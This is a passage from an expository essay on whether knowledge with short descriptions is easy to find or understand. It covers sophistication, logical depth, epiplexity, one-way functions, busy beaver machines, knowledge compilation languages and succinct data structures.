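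Sophistication suits the strong claim better than K does. People who think a network's knowledge is too rich to understand presumably mean that its regularities take many bits to state, not that it has memorised many telephone numbers. But Chaitin's theorem applies to sophistication too, since a string's sophistication can't exceed its K by more than a constant. Strings of high sophistication exist, but Finzi and colleagues point out that no proof can show that a particular string's sophistication is above a certain limit, often only a few thousand bits.

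### Logical depth, and three strings compared

Charles Bennett's logical depth, also from 1988, measures running time. The depth of a string is the number of steps that a program of nearly the shortest possible length needs to print it. The definition allows programs slightly longer than the shortest because a few extra bits may make a program enormously faster.

The three measures give different pictures of a million coin tosses, a million zeros and the first million binary digits of π:

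| String of a million bits | K | Sophistication | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | about 1,000,000 | a small constant | low: the program copies out a stored string |
| Zeros | a fixed program plus about 30 bits | a small constant | low: the program prints one symbol repeatedly |
| Digits of π | a fixed program plus about 30 bits | a small constant | somewhat higher: the program has to calculate the digits |

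The coin tosses have a very large K but almost no sophistication, because the set "all strings of a million bits" captures every regularity they have. The zeros and π have low sophistication because their K is small, and the model can't usefully be longer than the whole description. Only depth separates the zeros from π, and the difference is small, because a laptop can calculate a million binary digits of π in about a second.

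π is therefore simple by all three measures. But someone who found its digits in an unlabelled file would probably think they were random, and ordinary compression software would not shrink them. The reader would still have to find the short program that generates them.

### Short descriptions that are hard to find

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a much longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. A test is efficient if its number of steps is at most a fixed power of the length of its input. JAX, a software library for numerical computing, makes its random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key.

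If a good pseudorandom generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits, the Kolmogorov complexity K of the output is at most 256 bits plus the length of the generator. No efficient method can reliably discover from the output that K is this small. Such a method would find short descriptions for the generator's strings and none for coin tosses, and no efficient test can tell the two apart if the generator is good. The surveyor's encrypted table is unreadable for the same reason.

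Good generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. A one-way function f is easy to compute but hard to reverse, meaning that every efficient algorithm given f(x) for a random x has a negligible chance of finding any input that produces the same output. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, since nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, although most of cryptography depends on them.

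Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, connected this assumption to the search for short descriptions. They used a time-bounded version of K, written Kᵗ(x), which is the length of the shortest program that prints the n-bit string x within t(n) steps. A computer can always find Kᵗ(x), unlike K(x), by running every program up to about n bits long for t(n) steps. There are about 2ⁿ of these programs, and researchers in the Soviet Union were already asking in the 1960s whether any method could do much better than this exhaustive search.

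The theorem holds for every polynomial t(n) that is at least (1 + ε)n, where ε is any positive constant. For each of them, two statements are equivalent:

- One-way functions exist.
- Kᵗ is mildly hard on average. That is, there is a polynomial p such that every efficient algorithm, even one that uses random numbers, gets Kᵗ(x) wrong for at least a share 1/p(n) of all n-bit strings, once n is large enough.

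One direction of the proof uses a function that takes a number ℓ and a long string, runs the first ℓ bits of the string as a program for t(n) steps, and outputs ℓ together with whatever the program printed. Someone who could reverse this function could find Kᵗ(x) by looking for an input that gives (1, x), then (2, x), and so on, until they found one. So if Kᵗ is hard to compute, the function is hard to reverse. The other direction uses the argument about generators, but an algorithm that is right about most strings could still be wrong about every string a generator produces, because these are so rare. Liu and Pass avoid this problem with a generator that stretches its seed by only a few bits, so that its outputs make up a substantial share of all strings.

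The equivalence also holds for finding the shortest program, not just computing its length. So if one-way functions exist, no efficient method finds the shortest fast-running program for every data set, or even for all but a negligible share of them.

"Mildly" is a serious limitation, though, because the share of failures might be as small as one in n⁵. The theorem also concerns strings drawn uniformly at random, nearly all of which have no short description. Liu and Pass note that an algorithm can do very well by ignoring the content of x and answering n. For strings of a million bits, this answer is within about 20 bits of the truth for all but about one string in a million.

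Zimand (2024), in *On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression*, comes closer to the situation of someone with real data. One-way functions exist if and only if some source that an efficient program can imitate produces strings that are hard to compress almost optimally. Hard here means that every efficient compressor, more than 1 percent of the time, misses the optimum K(x) by at least a constant times (log n)² bits.

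The source in Zimand's proof tosses a coin. On heads it outputs n random bits, and on tails it outputs n bits from a generator with a seed of at most n^(1/3) bits. When n is a million, that seed has at most 100 bits. A good compressor would shrink the generator's strings almost to nothing and leave the random strings as they are. The difference in length would then distinguish the two kinds, which would break the generator. Compression remains hard even for someone who knows exactly how the source works and lacks only the seeds.

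So if one-way functions exist, a short description can exist but take too long to find. The theorems don't show that this is true of any natural body of knowledge. Zimand constructed the hard source for this purpose. The short model of the biased coin is easy to find by counting heads.

In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which held that computers can solve some problems only by trying nearly every possible answer. *Shock, vindication, regret* (The Standard, 2026), an interview with three of the field's leading researchers, reports that hundreds of studies had relied on the hypothesis. One-way functions may still exist, because an algorithm can be much faster than exhaustive search and still too slow to be efficient.

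### Epiplexity: structure for a reader with limited time

Finzi and colleagues wanted a measure of structure that treats a generator's output as noise, as any reader without the seed has to. Adding a time limit to sophistication doesn't produce such a measure. Koppel's requirement that the model always halt excludes interpreters because some programs run forever. With a time limit, an interpreter can stop any program that runs too long, so it always halts and can serve as the model for every string. Every string then gets the same small score.

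Their alternative, epiplexity, applies to a source of data X instead of a single string. They fix a time limit T and consider only programs that can, within T steps, both generate samples and state the probability of any given sample. Among these they choose the program P* that minimises

|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))],

the length of the program plus the average number of bits needed to record the data with its help. The epiplexity S_T(X) is the length of P*. The second term, for P*, is the time-bounded entropy H_T(X), the part of the data that remains unpredictable to a reader with that much time. This is a two-part code with a time limit on the model.

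A million bits from a good pseudorandom generator with a 256-bit seed have a Shannon entropy of at most 256 bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that for readers limited to polynomial time, such output has nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy, here about a million bits, and almost no epiplexity. They also prove that if one-way functions exist, some sources have epiplexity that grows at least logarithmically with the length of the data. That guaranteed amount is tiny compared with their estimates for real data.

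Nobody can search through all programs, so they consider only neural networks and estimate the length of P* from the course of training. The one of their two methods that needs less computation adds up how much worse the network predicted each new piece of data during training than the finished network would. On a graph of prediction error, this is the area between the curve and its final level. For example, if a network trains on a million tokens (fragments of words) and needs 3 bits per token on average during training but 2 at the end, the estimate is a million bits. The estimate is near zero for random data, because the error never falls, and low for very simple data, because the error falls at once.

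This method isn't rigorous, because it subtracts one upper bound from another, and the difference need not be an upper bound on anything. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) partly justifies it with a theorem relating this kind of area to the description length of the trained weights. The stricter method trains a "student" network on text that a "teacher" network generates, and counts the bits needed to convey that text to someone who already has the student. This gives an actual code for the student. According to *Requential Coding* (2026), the stricter method takes about 2.33 times as much arithmetic as ordinary training. Finzi and colleagues found that the first method's estimates are typically several times higher than the stricter method's, but that both rank data sets in a similar order.

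In one experiment with elementary cellular automata, they trained networks to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps, and measured the results on 100 million tokens. Each cell contains 0 or 1, and its next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. These three values have eight possible combinations, so eight bits specify the whole rule.

| Rule | Prediction error during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
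|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | falls to the minimum almost at once | low | low |
| 30 | does not fall | maximal | almost none |
| 54 | keeps falling slowly | medium | high |

Rule 15 gives each cell the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so 48 steps just shift the row by 48 places. Rule 30 scrambles the row, and rule 54 produces small patterns that travel along it and collide. All three rules are eight bits long, so a rule's length doesn't show how much there is to learn about its consequences.

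However, the result for rule 30 doesn't fit the definition. A short program that applies the rule 48 times predicts every cell correctly with 3,072 look-ups per row, using far less time than the networks did, so by the definition rule 30 should have almost no time-bounded entropy. The measurement shows only what this type of network learned, while the definition allows any program that runs in the same time. Finzi and colleagues list the fixed type of network among their sources of error, but expect such errors to be minor.

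In another of their experiments, such a short, exact solution can displace a longer one. Networks were trained to predict the row of cells that rule 54 produces after 64 steps. Some predicted this final row directly, and others wrote out every fourth row along the way. With little computing time, direct prediction gave the shorter total description, and its epiplexity rose with more training, probably because the networks learned more of the travelling patterns and their collisions. Above a certain amount of computing time, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better and epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had learned the rule itself.

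A reader with limited time may therefore need a longer description than a reader with plenty of time. For example, someone who can't apply the rule 64 times has to know a catalogue of patterns instead. Time also affects what counts as noise, because a reader can't distinguish a regularity from chance if it takes too long to exploit.

Among natural data sets, Finzi and colleagues found the most epiplexity in text, less in chess games and the least in small images, where over 99 percent of the information was random. They also derived a formula for very large data sets and unlimited computing time from published measurements of how prediction improves with more data. With the constants they list, the formula gives about 90 billion bits of structure for a trillion tokens of text, or 3 percent of the total information. For a trillion tokens of images 32 pixels square, it gives about 5 billion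 bits, or 0.2 percent.

These figures come from the method that needs less computing and may be several times too high, but they still support Suzuki and Wang's hypothesis that the regularities of human language take a great many bits to write down. At the reading speed Suzuki and Wang assume, 90 billion bits would take more than 22 years to read. But the figures measure only the descriptions that networks learn. Finzi and colleagues concede that much simpler programs might do as well given vastly more computing time, for instance by simulating the laws of physics.

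They propose epiplexity as a guide to choosing training data. They don't claim that data with more epiplexity will improve performance on any particular task, because the structure a network learns may be irrelevant to that task. They also don't offer epiplexity as a measure of what people can understand.

### The complete table of perfect chess

A short program can generate a table with a best move for every position in chess. It first lists all legal positions and marks those in which the game is over. Then it works backwards, marking a position as a win if some move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and as a loss if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. When it can mark no more positions this way, the rest are draws. If several moves are equally good, the program picks the first in alphabetical order.

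Finzi and colleagues estimate that the rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, so the K of the whole table is probably a few thousand bits. This depends on the program choosing alphabetically among equally good moves. If it tossed a coin instead, K would have to include the result of every toss. The table would have about 5 × 10⁴⁴ entries, which is too many for anyone to store, and nobody could run the program to the end.

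The program and the table contain the same knowledge, but the table would be far easier to inspect. If it existed and were in order, anyone could look up a position in about 150 comparisons. Someone with only the program would have to work through an impossibly large number of continuations to find the move for a typical middlegame position. There are 20 ways to play the first move, 400 ways to play the first two and 8,902 ways to play the first three.

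Comprehensibility is just as uneven. Muggleton and colleagues test it by whether a person can tell what the program would play in an unfamiliar position. A beginner can follow every line of the program and still fail that test. The table wouldn't help much either, because it gives the moves without reasons.

The table also appears to be logically deep, since no known short program produces it quickly. Its K and sophistication are both low, so neither reflects this difficulty.

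Players with limited time use longer descriptions. The chess program AlphaZero started with only the rules and trained by playing against itself, and its network ended with tens of millions of weights. Finzi and colleagues regard the information in these weights as a product of the computation. Human players rely on books about openings, endgames and the value of the pieces. A shelf of these books takes up far more bits than the perfect program, but is much more useful to someone trying to understand a position.

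### Small Turing machines

A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a fixed number of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. For a machine with six states and two symbols, the table has only 12 entries. There are about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ of these machines, so 58 bits, less than eight characters of ordinary text, are enough to specify any one of them.

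It can be extremely hard to determine whether such a machine ever halts when it starts on a blank tape. The busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any n-state machine that eventually halts. No program can compute BB(n) for every n, because it could then be used to solve the halting problem, which no program can do. To establish BB(n) for even one n, mathematicians have to determine whether each n-state machine halts.

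An online collaboration called bbchallenge did this for five states, proving in 2024 that BB(5) is 47,176,870 and checking the proof with the software Coq. The six-state case is still unsolved. One six-state machine halts only after more steps than a tower of eleven million tens (10^10^10 and so on), so simulation alone could never show that it halts. On 30 October 2026, bbchallenge's *BB(6)* page listed 608 machines that were not known either to halt or to run forever, counting equivalent ones once. All of them had run for at least ten trillion steps.

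For some of these machines, people know exactly what they do. One is Antihydra, which the collaboration identified in June 2024. Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limits of Computability*, give its complete behaviour in three rules. After 11 steps the tape represents two numbers, a = 0 and b = 4. From then on:

- If b is even, a rises by 2 and b becomes 3b/2 + 2.
- If b is odd and a is above 0, a falls by 1 and b becomes 3(b − 1)/2 + 3.
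- If b is odd and a is 0, the machine halts.

The pair (a, b) therefore goes from (0, 4) to (2, 8), (4, 14), (6, 23), (5, 36) and so on. Antihydra halts only if, at some point, more than two thirds of the values of b so far have been odd. If b were odd or even at random, like a fair coin flip, a would rise by half a unit per round on average, so the machine almost certainly runs forever, but nobody has proved it.

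Antihydra has a short, exact description that a schoolchild could use to predict its next ten rounds, but mathematicians don't yet know whether the machine ever halts. Dos Santos and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built an AI system that found descriptions of this kind for eleven more six-state machines and proved them correct in Lean. No one yet knows whether any of the eleven halts.

For somewhat larger machines, the standard axioms of mathematics, known as ZFC, can't settle the question. The usual construction is a machine that searches for a contradiction in a set of axioms and halts if it finds one. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, consistent axioms of this strength can't prove their own consistency, so they can't prove that the machine runs forever. Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson designed the first such machine for set theory, which had about 8,000 states. Later work reduced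 the number to 745, as Aaronson reported in *Life, blogging, and the Busy Beaver function go on*. By February 2026, according to bbchallenge's monthly research report *TMBR* (2026), there was a 493-state machine for which even a stronger system than ZFC can't settle the question. Its instruction table takes up about 10,800 bits, or less than two pages of text.

Aaronson has conjectured that ordinary set theory cannot determine the busy beaver number for 20-state machines. Nobody has identified a six-state machine for which set theory provably cannot settle whether it halts, and Dos Santos and colleagues say it is speculative that Antihydra and its relatives are close to that limit.

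## Theorems on representation languages and data structures: what quick answers cost in space

Questions about a machine like Antihydra are harder to answer than questions about finite knowledge of yes-or-no facts, because a computer can answer any of the latter by checking every combination of yes and no. But 40 facts have about 1.1 trillion combinations, so it matters whether the knowledge is stored in a form that gives the answer sooner.

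Two branches of computer science study how the same knowledge can be stored in different forms. Knowledge compilation compares languages for writing logical statements. Research on succinct data structures looks for the least memory a computer needs to store data and still answer questions about it quickly. Switching between universal programming languages adds only a constant to the length of a description. Most logical languages are much weaker, and switching between them can make a statement a million times longer.

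### Five ways to write one statement

Suppose a host invites 20 couples to a party and knows only that both members of at least one couple will come. If a yes-or-no variable records whether each of the 40 guests comes, this knowledge can be written as the function x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + … + x₃₉x₄₀, where multiplication means "and" and addition means "or".

The most natural way to write it is as a 20-line list of alternatives: guests 1 and 2 both come, or guests 3 and 4 both come, and so on. Logicians call a list like this, in which each alternative is a combination of facts, disjunctive normal form (DNF).

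Conjunctive normal form (CNF) is a list of conditions, called clauses, that must all hold. Each clause requires at least one of several facts to be true. In CNF, the host's knowledge needs one clause for every way of picking one person from each of the 20 couples, and each clause requires at least one of the 20 people picked to come. That makes 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, clauses. None can be dropped, because if only the 20 people a clause leaves out came to the party, that clause would fail and all the others would hold.

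CNF is sometimes far more compact than DNF. For 20 couples, the statement "at least one member of every couple will come" takes 20 clauses in CNF and 1,048,576 alternatives in DNF. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2002) uses formulas like this one to prove that neither language can always match the other's compactness.

The host could also write out every guest list that fits the information. Logicians call these lists models, and Darwiche and Marquis call the language that writes out every model MODS. There are four possibilities for each couple, three of which leave it incomplete, so there are 4²⁰ − 3²⁰ models, or about 1.1 trillion.

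The remaining option is a flowchart called an ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD). It tests one variable at a time, in the same order on every path, and merges branches that continue identically. *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation* (Bryant, 1986) uses this same function to show how much the order affects the diagram's size. With n couples, the diagram has 2n + 2 nodes if the order keeps partners next to each other, but 2ⁿ⁺¹ if it lists one member of every couple first and then all their partners.

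If the host at the door calls out partners' names one after the other, the host only has to remember whether a complete couple has already come in and whether the last person called was there. If the host first calls one member of every couple, the host must remember exactly which of those 20 people came, since any of them might be half of a complete couple. There are 2²⁰ possibilities, and because a flowchart has no memory, each one needs its own branch.

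| Form of the host's knowledge | Size |
|---|---|
| DNF | 20 alternatives of 2 names each |
| CNF | 1,048,576 clauses of 20 names each |
| OBDD, partners next to each other | 42 nodes |
| OBDD, one member of every couple first | 2,097,152 nodes |
| MODS | 1,096,024,843,375 guest lists |

If each node stores its variable and the addresses of the next two nodes, the small diagram fits into 756 bits and the large one takes about 100 million. But a short program can print any of the five versions, so K is small and nearly the same for all of them.

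Finding the best order is coNP-complete, so nobody expects an efficient method that always works. In Bryant's experience, a person with some understanding of the subject can usually choose a good order without much difficulty.

### Succinctness, and the questions each language can answer

In knowledge compilation, a computer does a lot of work once to translate a body of knowledge into a language that lets it answer many later questions quickly. Darwiche and Marquis compare more than a dozen such languages by their succinctness and by which questions they let a computer answer in polynomial time.

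They call a language L₁ at least as succinct as L₂ if there is a polynomial p such that every sentence α of L₂ has an equivalent sentence β in L₁ with

|β| ≤ p(|α|),

where |α| and |β| are the sizes of the sentences. If this is true in one direction only, L₁ is strictly more succinct, written L₁ < L₂. The definition ignores moderate differences, so two languages can be equally succinct even if one always needs the square of the other's length. It also requires only that β exists, and finding it may take a very long time.

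All their languages are restricted versions of negation normal form, in which "and" and "or" connect variables and negated variables, and a part that occurs several times counts only once. One series of restrictions gives the ordering

DNNF < d-DNNF < FBDD < OBDD < OBDD with a fixed order < MODS.

| Language | Requirement | Questions it adds to those above |
|---|---|---|
| DNNF (decomposable negation normal form) | parts connected by "and" share no variables | Can the statement be true at all? Does a given clause follow from it? What are its models? |
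| d-DNNF (deterministic DNNF) | in addition, alternatives connected by "or" exclude each other | Is it always true? Does a given combination of facts guarantee it? How many models does it have? |
| FBDD (free binary decision diagram) | a flowchart that asks about each variable at most once on any path | none |
| OBDD | every path uses the same order | Are two statements equivalent? |
| OBDD with a fixed order | all diagrams use one agreed order | Does one statement follow from another? |
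| MODS | a list of all models | none |

Each useful restriction makes some shortcut valid. "A and B" can be impossible even if A and B are each possible, as with "guest 1 comes" and "guest 1 stays at home". This cannot happen if A and B share no variables, so with DNNF a computer can check the two parts separately. If the alternatives connected by "or" also exclude each other, the computer can count models without counting any twice. It adds the counts for the alternatives and multiplies the counts for the parts connected by "and", with a small correction for variables that an alternative leaves out. From the 42-node diagram, it can count the host's 1.1 trillion possible guest lists in a few dozen steps.

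Extra length doesn't always bring quicker answers. DNF is less succinct than DNNF, yet of the eight questions, DNNF quickly answers every one that DNF does. Moving from MODS to d-DNNF can make a statement exponentially shorter, and the only losses are the quick test of whether one statement follows from another and possibly the quick test of whether two are equivalent. With DNNF, but not with OBDDs, one can also quickly delete a chosen set of variables while keeping everything the knowledge implies about the others. This is useful to someone who only wants to know what the host's information implies about five particular guests.

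### Knowledge with no compact form that answers quickly

Clausal entailment is the question of whether a given clause follows from the stored knowledge. Suppose a factory has a long list of operating rules, and an inspector wants to know whether they guarantee that at least one of valves 3 and 7 is always closed. There may be no single rule that mentions both valves, in which case the inspector can't just look the answer up.

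Darwiche and Marquis cite a classical result due to Selman and Kautz and to Cadoli and Donini. No method can compile every body of propositional knowledge into a form of polynomial size that answers all clausal entailment questions in polynomial time, unless NP is contained in P/poly. NP consists of the problems whose solutions are easy to check. P/poly consists of the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time with a cheat sheet of polynomial length that is the same for all inputs of a given length.

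The result follows because the compiled knowledge could serve as the cheat sheet. With 100 variables, there are 1,293,600 possible clauses that mention three different variables, each either plain or negated. Suppose a knowledge base states every one of them in the form "if switch i is on, clause i holds". Deciding whether a chosen set of these clauses can all be true together is 3-SAT, one of the hardest problems in NP. The set is contradictory exactly when the knowledge base implies that at least one of the corresponding switches is off, and that statement is itself a clause. A compact version of the knowledge base with quick clausal entailment could therefore be used to solve every 3-SAT problem on 100 variables quickly, and the same construction works for any other number of variables.

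The general result depends on the assumption that NP is not contained in P/poly. Most researchers believe this, but nobody has proved it. If it were false, the polynomial hierarchy, an infinite series of apparently ever larger classes of problems, would collapse to its second level. People could also compile any knowledge base by storing it alongside a polynomial amount of extra data that makes entailment questions about knowledge bases of that size quick to answer. Proving the general result without the assumption would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP.

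Some results for individual languages need no such condition. In *A Strongly Exponential Separation of DNNFs from CNF Formulas*, Bova, Capelli and colleagues (2014) constructed CNF statements on n variables whose smallest DNNF has size at least 2^(cn), for some constant c above zero. Each statement is like a set of rules for guarding a museum, where every corridor needs a guard in the room at at least one end. The CNF has one two-variable clause per corridor, so it is short and easy to read.

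The museum's layout makes the DNNF so large. Bova and colleagues used networks called expanders, in which each room has only a few corridors but any large group of rooms has many corridors to the rest. A DNNF has to divide the rooms into groups that share no variables, and any such division cuts many corridors. Each branch must therefore fix in advance where the guards for the cut corridors stand. A branch then covers only a tiny share of the permitted arrangements, so covering them all takes exponentially many branches.

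A later paper, *Knowledge Compilation Meets Communication Complexity* (Bova, Capelli and colleagues, 2016), related the size of a DNNF to the number of bits two people must exchange to compute a function when each knows only some of the variables. The paper used this to prove, again unconditionally, that d-DNNF can be exponentially longer than DNNF.

Such theorems are about particular languages and are easy to over-interpret. The museum's clauses are already in prime implicate form, meaning that any clause that follows from the rules contains one of the rules. A computer can therefore test whether a clause follows by looking for a rule inside it, which takes linear time. The original rules are short, readable and quick to query, and translating them into a huge DNNF would not make any more of the questions on the list easy. For other knowledge, however, the prime implicate form can be exponentially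 longer than the CNF.

The space needed depends more on how interconnected the knowledge is than on how much of it there is. According to *Parameterized Compilation Lower Bounds for Restricted CNF-formulas* (2016), a CNF of size n has a DNNF of size at most 2^(ck) · n, where c is a constant and k is the formula's incidence treewidth, which measures how far the network of variables and clauses is from being a tree. For example, if the formula described a museum whose rooms formed a single row, k would be 1, and the DNNF would grow only in proportion to the museum.

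This partly supports Cheng's claim that tightly coupled variables are hard to capture in rules, since coupling can make descriptions in some rule languages impractically long. But the museum's two-variable clauses are also discrete rules, and they describe the coupling briefly and exactly.

### Languages for people and languages for machines

Darwiche and Marquis distinguish representation languages, which people should be able to read and write fairly easily, from target compilation languages, which only have to let a machine answer questions quickly. CNF and if-then rules are representation languages. Huang and Darwiche, in *The Language of Search*, explain that CNF often suits engineers because a system's behaviour is frequently the combined behaviour of its components, so engineers can write clauses for each component.

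But few of the usual questions have quick answers in CNF. According to Darwiche and Marquis, the languages that are best for machines are unsuitable for people to write or interpret directly. So even a small logical statement can be easy for a machine to inspect but hard for a person to understand. Darwiche and Marquis relied on their own judgement of what people find readable. Booth, Muise and Shah (2019) tested people on such languages in *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map* and found that the formula properties usually associated with interpretability predicted comprehension poorly.

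The larger of the two party diagrams stores knowledge that only a machine can use comfortably. Nobody could take in its two million nodes, but a computer can check any guest list in at most 40 steps and count all the suitable ones in a fraction of a second.

Multiplication, by contrast, has a method that fits on one page but needs a large diagram. Bryant proved that for any order of the variables, at least one bit of the product of two n-bit numbers needs at least 2^(n/8) nodes. This bound is only 256 nodes for 64-bit numbers, but Bryant suspected that the true minimum was far higher. In experiments, 5,000 nodes were enough for numbers of up to 8 bits, while some outputs for numbers longer than 10 bits needed more than 100,000.

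With a compact diagram of the statement a × b = c, anyone could fix the bits of c, exclude the trivial factor 1 and follow a path to a pair of factors. This would break the many codes that depend on factoring being hard. The schoolbook method of multiplication is easy to understand, but it doesn't help anyone find the factors of a product.

In *Boolean Nearest Neighbor Language in the Knowledge Compilation Map*, Čepek and Glišić (2024) added a language to the map that stores examples with known answers and gives each new case the answer of the most similar example. It can represent "most of the 39 guests came" with two examples, one where everyone came (yes) and one where no one did (no). The same statement takes about 69 billion clauses in CNF. But "an odd number of guests came" needs all 2³⁹ (about 550 billion) possible guest lists as examples, whereas an OBDD needs only 79 nodes.

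Each of these two statements can be written as one short sentence of English, so a huge representation in one of these languages is weak evidence that the knowledge itself is hard to understand.

### Compressed data that a computer can still search

Working out what follows from a set of rules can take a great deal of computation, but looking up stored facts takes little, even in compressed data. The surveyor's archive was slow to consult only because ordinary compression software makes the encoding of each part of a file depend on the parts before it.

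Suppose a gas company keeps a row of 2³⁰ bits (about 1.07 billion), one for each address in its records, set to 1 if the address has a gas connection. The operation rank(k) counts the 1s among the first k bits, and select(j) gives the position of the jth 1. Programs that search trees, graphs and texts use both operations constantly.

Finding a rank from the bits alone may require counting through the whole row. Storing the answer for every position would make each query immediate but take about 30 times as much space. A compromise is to store a running total every 65,536 bits and, every 512 bits, the count of ones since the last total. To find a rank, the computer adds two stored numbers and counts the ones in at most 512 more bits, which is eight 64-bit memory words. The stored numbers take up 3.2 percent as much space as the original row.

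Theorists have greatly reduced the spare space needed. As Pătrașcu recounts in *A Lower Bound for Succinct Rank Queries* (2009), Jacobson in 1989 and Clark and Munro in 1996 found the first structures that answer rank queries in a constant number of steps using spare space whose share of the total approaches zero as the row gets longer.

The row can sometimes be compressed too. If only 1 percent of the addresses have a connection, a row of this length has a minimum size of about 87 million bits, a twelfth of the original. Later structures come close to that minimum and still answer rank queries quickly. One method cuts the row into short blocks and stores only each block's number of ones and its position in a list of all blocks with that many ones. The computer can then decode any block without unpacking the others.

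The FM-index, which Paolo Ferragina and Giovanni Manzini introduced in 2000, does the same for text. It relies on a rearrangement called the Burrows–Wheeler transform. Take the word "banana", add an end mark #, write down every rotation of the result and sort the rotations alphabetically, with # before all the letters:

| Row | Rotation | Last letter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | #banana | a |
| 2 | a#banan | n |
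| 3 | ana#ban | n |
| 4 | anana#b | b |
| 5 | banana# | # |
| 6 | na#bana | a |
| 7 | nana#ba | a |

The index keeps only the last column, "annb#aa", in compressed form, along with some counts. In a long English text, most rows that begin with "he " end with t, so this column contains long runs of the same letter and compresses well.

To find "ana", the computer works backwards from the final a:

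1. Rows 2 to 4 begin with "a".
2. The last letters of those rows include the first and second n in the column. They correspond to the first and second rows that begin with n, which are rows 6 and 7, so these begin with "na".
3. The last letters of rows 6 and 7 are the second and third a in the column. They correspond to the second and third rows that begin with a, which are rows 3 and 4. Two rows begin with "ana", so it occurs twice in the word.

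Each step requires only a rank query, which counts how often a letter occurs above a certain row. For a fixed alphabet, counting the occurrences of a phrase of p letters takes a number of steps proportional to p, however long the text is. Finding the position of each occurrence takes somewhat more than log n further steps in a text of n letters.

The original index needed at most about 5nHₖ bits, plus a remainder that becomes negligible relative to n as n grows. Hₖ is the average number of bits per letter that an ideal compressor would use if it predicted each letter from the k letters before it. Later versions reduced the factor of 5 to about 1, so a searchable text can be about as small as a well-compressed one. Bowtie and BWA, two programs that match DNA fragments to the human genome, use indexes of this type.

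A person who opened such an index would see gibberish like "annb#aa". A machine can inspect it easily, but a reader would first have to turn it back into ordinary text.

### The spare space that quick lookups require

Removing all the spare space makes answers slower. The proofs use the cell-probe model, in which memory is divided into cells of w bits and a query's time is the number of cells it reads. Because the model doesn't count computation, its lower bounds apply to every program and every way of arranging the data. They don't depend on an unproved assumption like the one about NP and P/poly.

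Pătrașcu proved that a structure that answers rank queries about n bits by reading t cells must occupy at least

n + n / w^(ct)

bits, where c is a constant. The proof exploits the fact that the answers overlap. The number of ones in the first 100 bits, for example, largely determines the number in the first 110. If two groups of queries read entirely different cells, both sets of cells must contain this shared information, which wastes space. A structure with little spare space therefore has some cells that a large share of queries read.

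Pătrașcu then imagines copying those popular cells to a public notice that every query can consult without it counting as a read. Each round of copying lowers the average number of reads by at least some constant and lengthens the notice by a factor of roughly w. After a number of rounds proportional to t, queries need no further reads, so the notice must contain about as much information as the whole row. The notice started with r bits, where r is the spare space, so r multiplied by w once per round must be at least about n.

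Yu (2018), in *Optimal Succinct Rank Data Structure via Approximate Nonnegative Tensor Decomposition*, found a structure that matches this limit up to a constant factor in the number of reads. The theorems leave the constant c open. If it were 1, the gas company's row of 2³⁰ bits would need the following amounts of spare space with 64-bit cells:

| Cells read per query | Spare bits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16,777,216 (1.6 percent of the row) |
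| 2 | 262,144 |
| 3 | 4,096 |
| 4 | 64 |
| 5 | 1 |

The real figures will differ, but the exponential fall is correct. Yu's most striking result is about the last spare bit. If a structure uses exactly n bits, each possible content of the memory stands for a different row, and only one of them stands for the row of all zeros. To confirm that there are no ones at all, a program has to read every cell, which is nearly 17 million cells for the gas company. With n + 1 bits, a number of reads proportional to log n / log log n is enough. That ratio is about 6 for the gas company, before multiplying by the constant. (Yu's structure needs more than one spare bit on a real computer, which has to store tables for some of the calculations that the model treats as free.)

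Leaving the original data in place takes more space. If the row must stay unchanged beside a separate index, the smallest possible index shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of reads instead of exponentially. *Optimal Trade-Off for Succinct String Indexes* (2010) gives matching upper and lower limits for separate indexes on texts. Keeping the data in their plain, readable order therefore provably takes extra space, but the amount is small, and even the simple index for the gas company needs only 3.2 percent.

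Other questions need more space. In 2003, Gál and Miltersen proved the first lower bounds in the unrestricted cell-probe model, for the problem of storing a polynomial's coefficients and returning its value at a queried point. If a structure stores n bits of data with r spare bits and reads t cells per query, r · t must be at least proportional to n / log n. For 2³⁰ bits of data, ignoring the constant factor, a structure with 1,000 spare bits would have to read about 36,000 cells per query. Each value depends on all the coefficients, so no small group of cells determines the answer. Pătrașcu calls the problem somewhat unnatural and doubts that anyone will find a compact structure that solves it quickly.

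A telephone directory makes it easy to find a subscriber's number but hard to find the subscriber from a number. A second copy sorted by number would solve this but double the space. Golynski proved in 2009 that for a list in which every entry has exactly one partner, a structure that supports lookup in both directions must have r · t² at least proportional to the size of the list, where r is the spare space and t is the number of reads. Pătrașcu reports that this limit is tight, so allowing ten times as many reads reduces the necessary spare space by a factor of a hundred.

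These limits all apply to data that never change. Storing a set that allows additions and deletions takes more spare space, and most known structures that support rank and select at the best possible speed need at least a constant number of spare bits per element. *Achieving Optimal Redundancy for Small Dynamic Rank/Select Dictionaries* (2026) gives matching upper and lower limits for small sets, but how to get below a constant number of spare bits per element at optimal speed remains open.

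The same paper cites a lower limit on operation time for changeable dictionaries, which only have to report whether an element is in the set. If the spare space per element is proportional to the result of applying the logarithm k times to n, the number of elements, each operation takes time at least proportional to k. For a billion elements, applying the logarithm once gives about 30, twice about 5, and three times a little over 2, so the limit rises very slowly as the spare space shrinks.

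## Experiments with people: whether shorter descriptions are easier to understand

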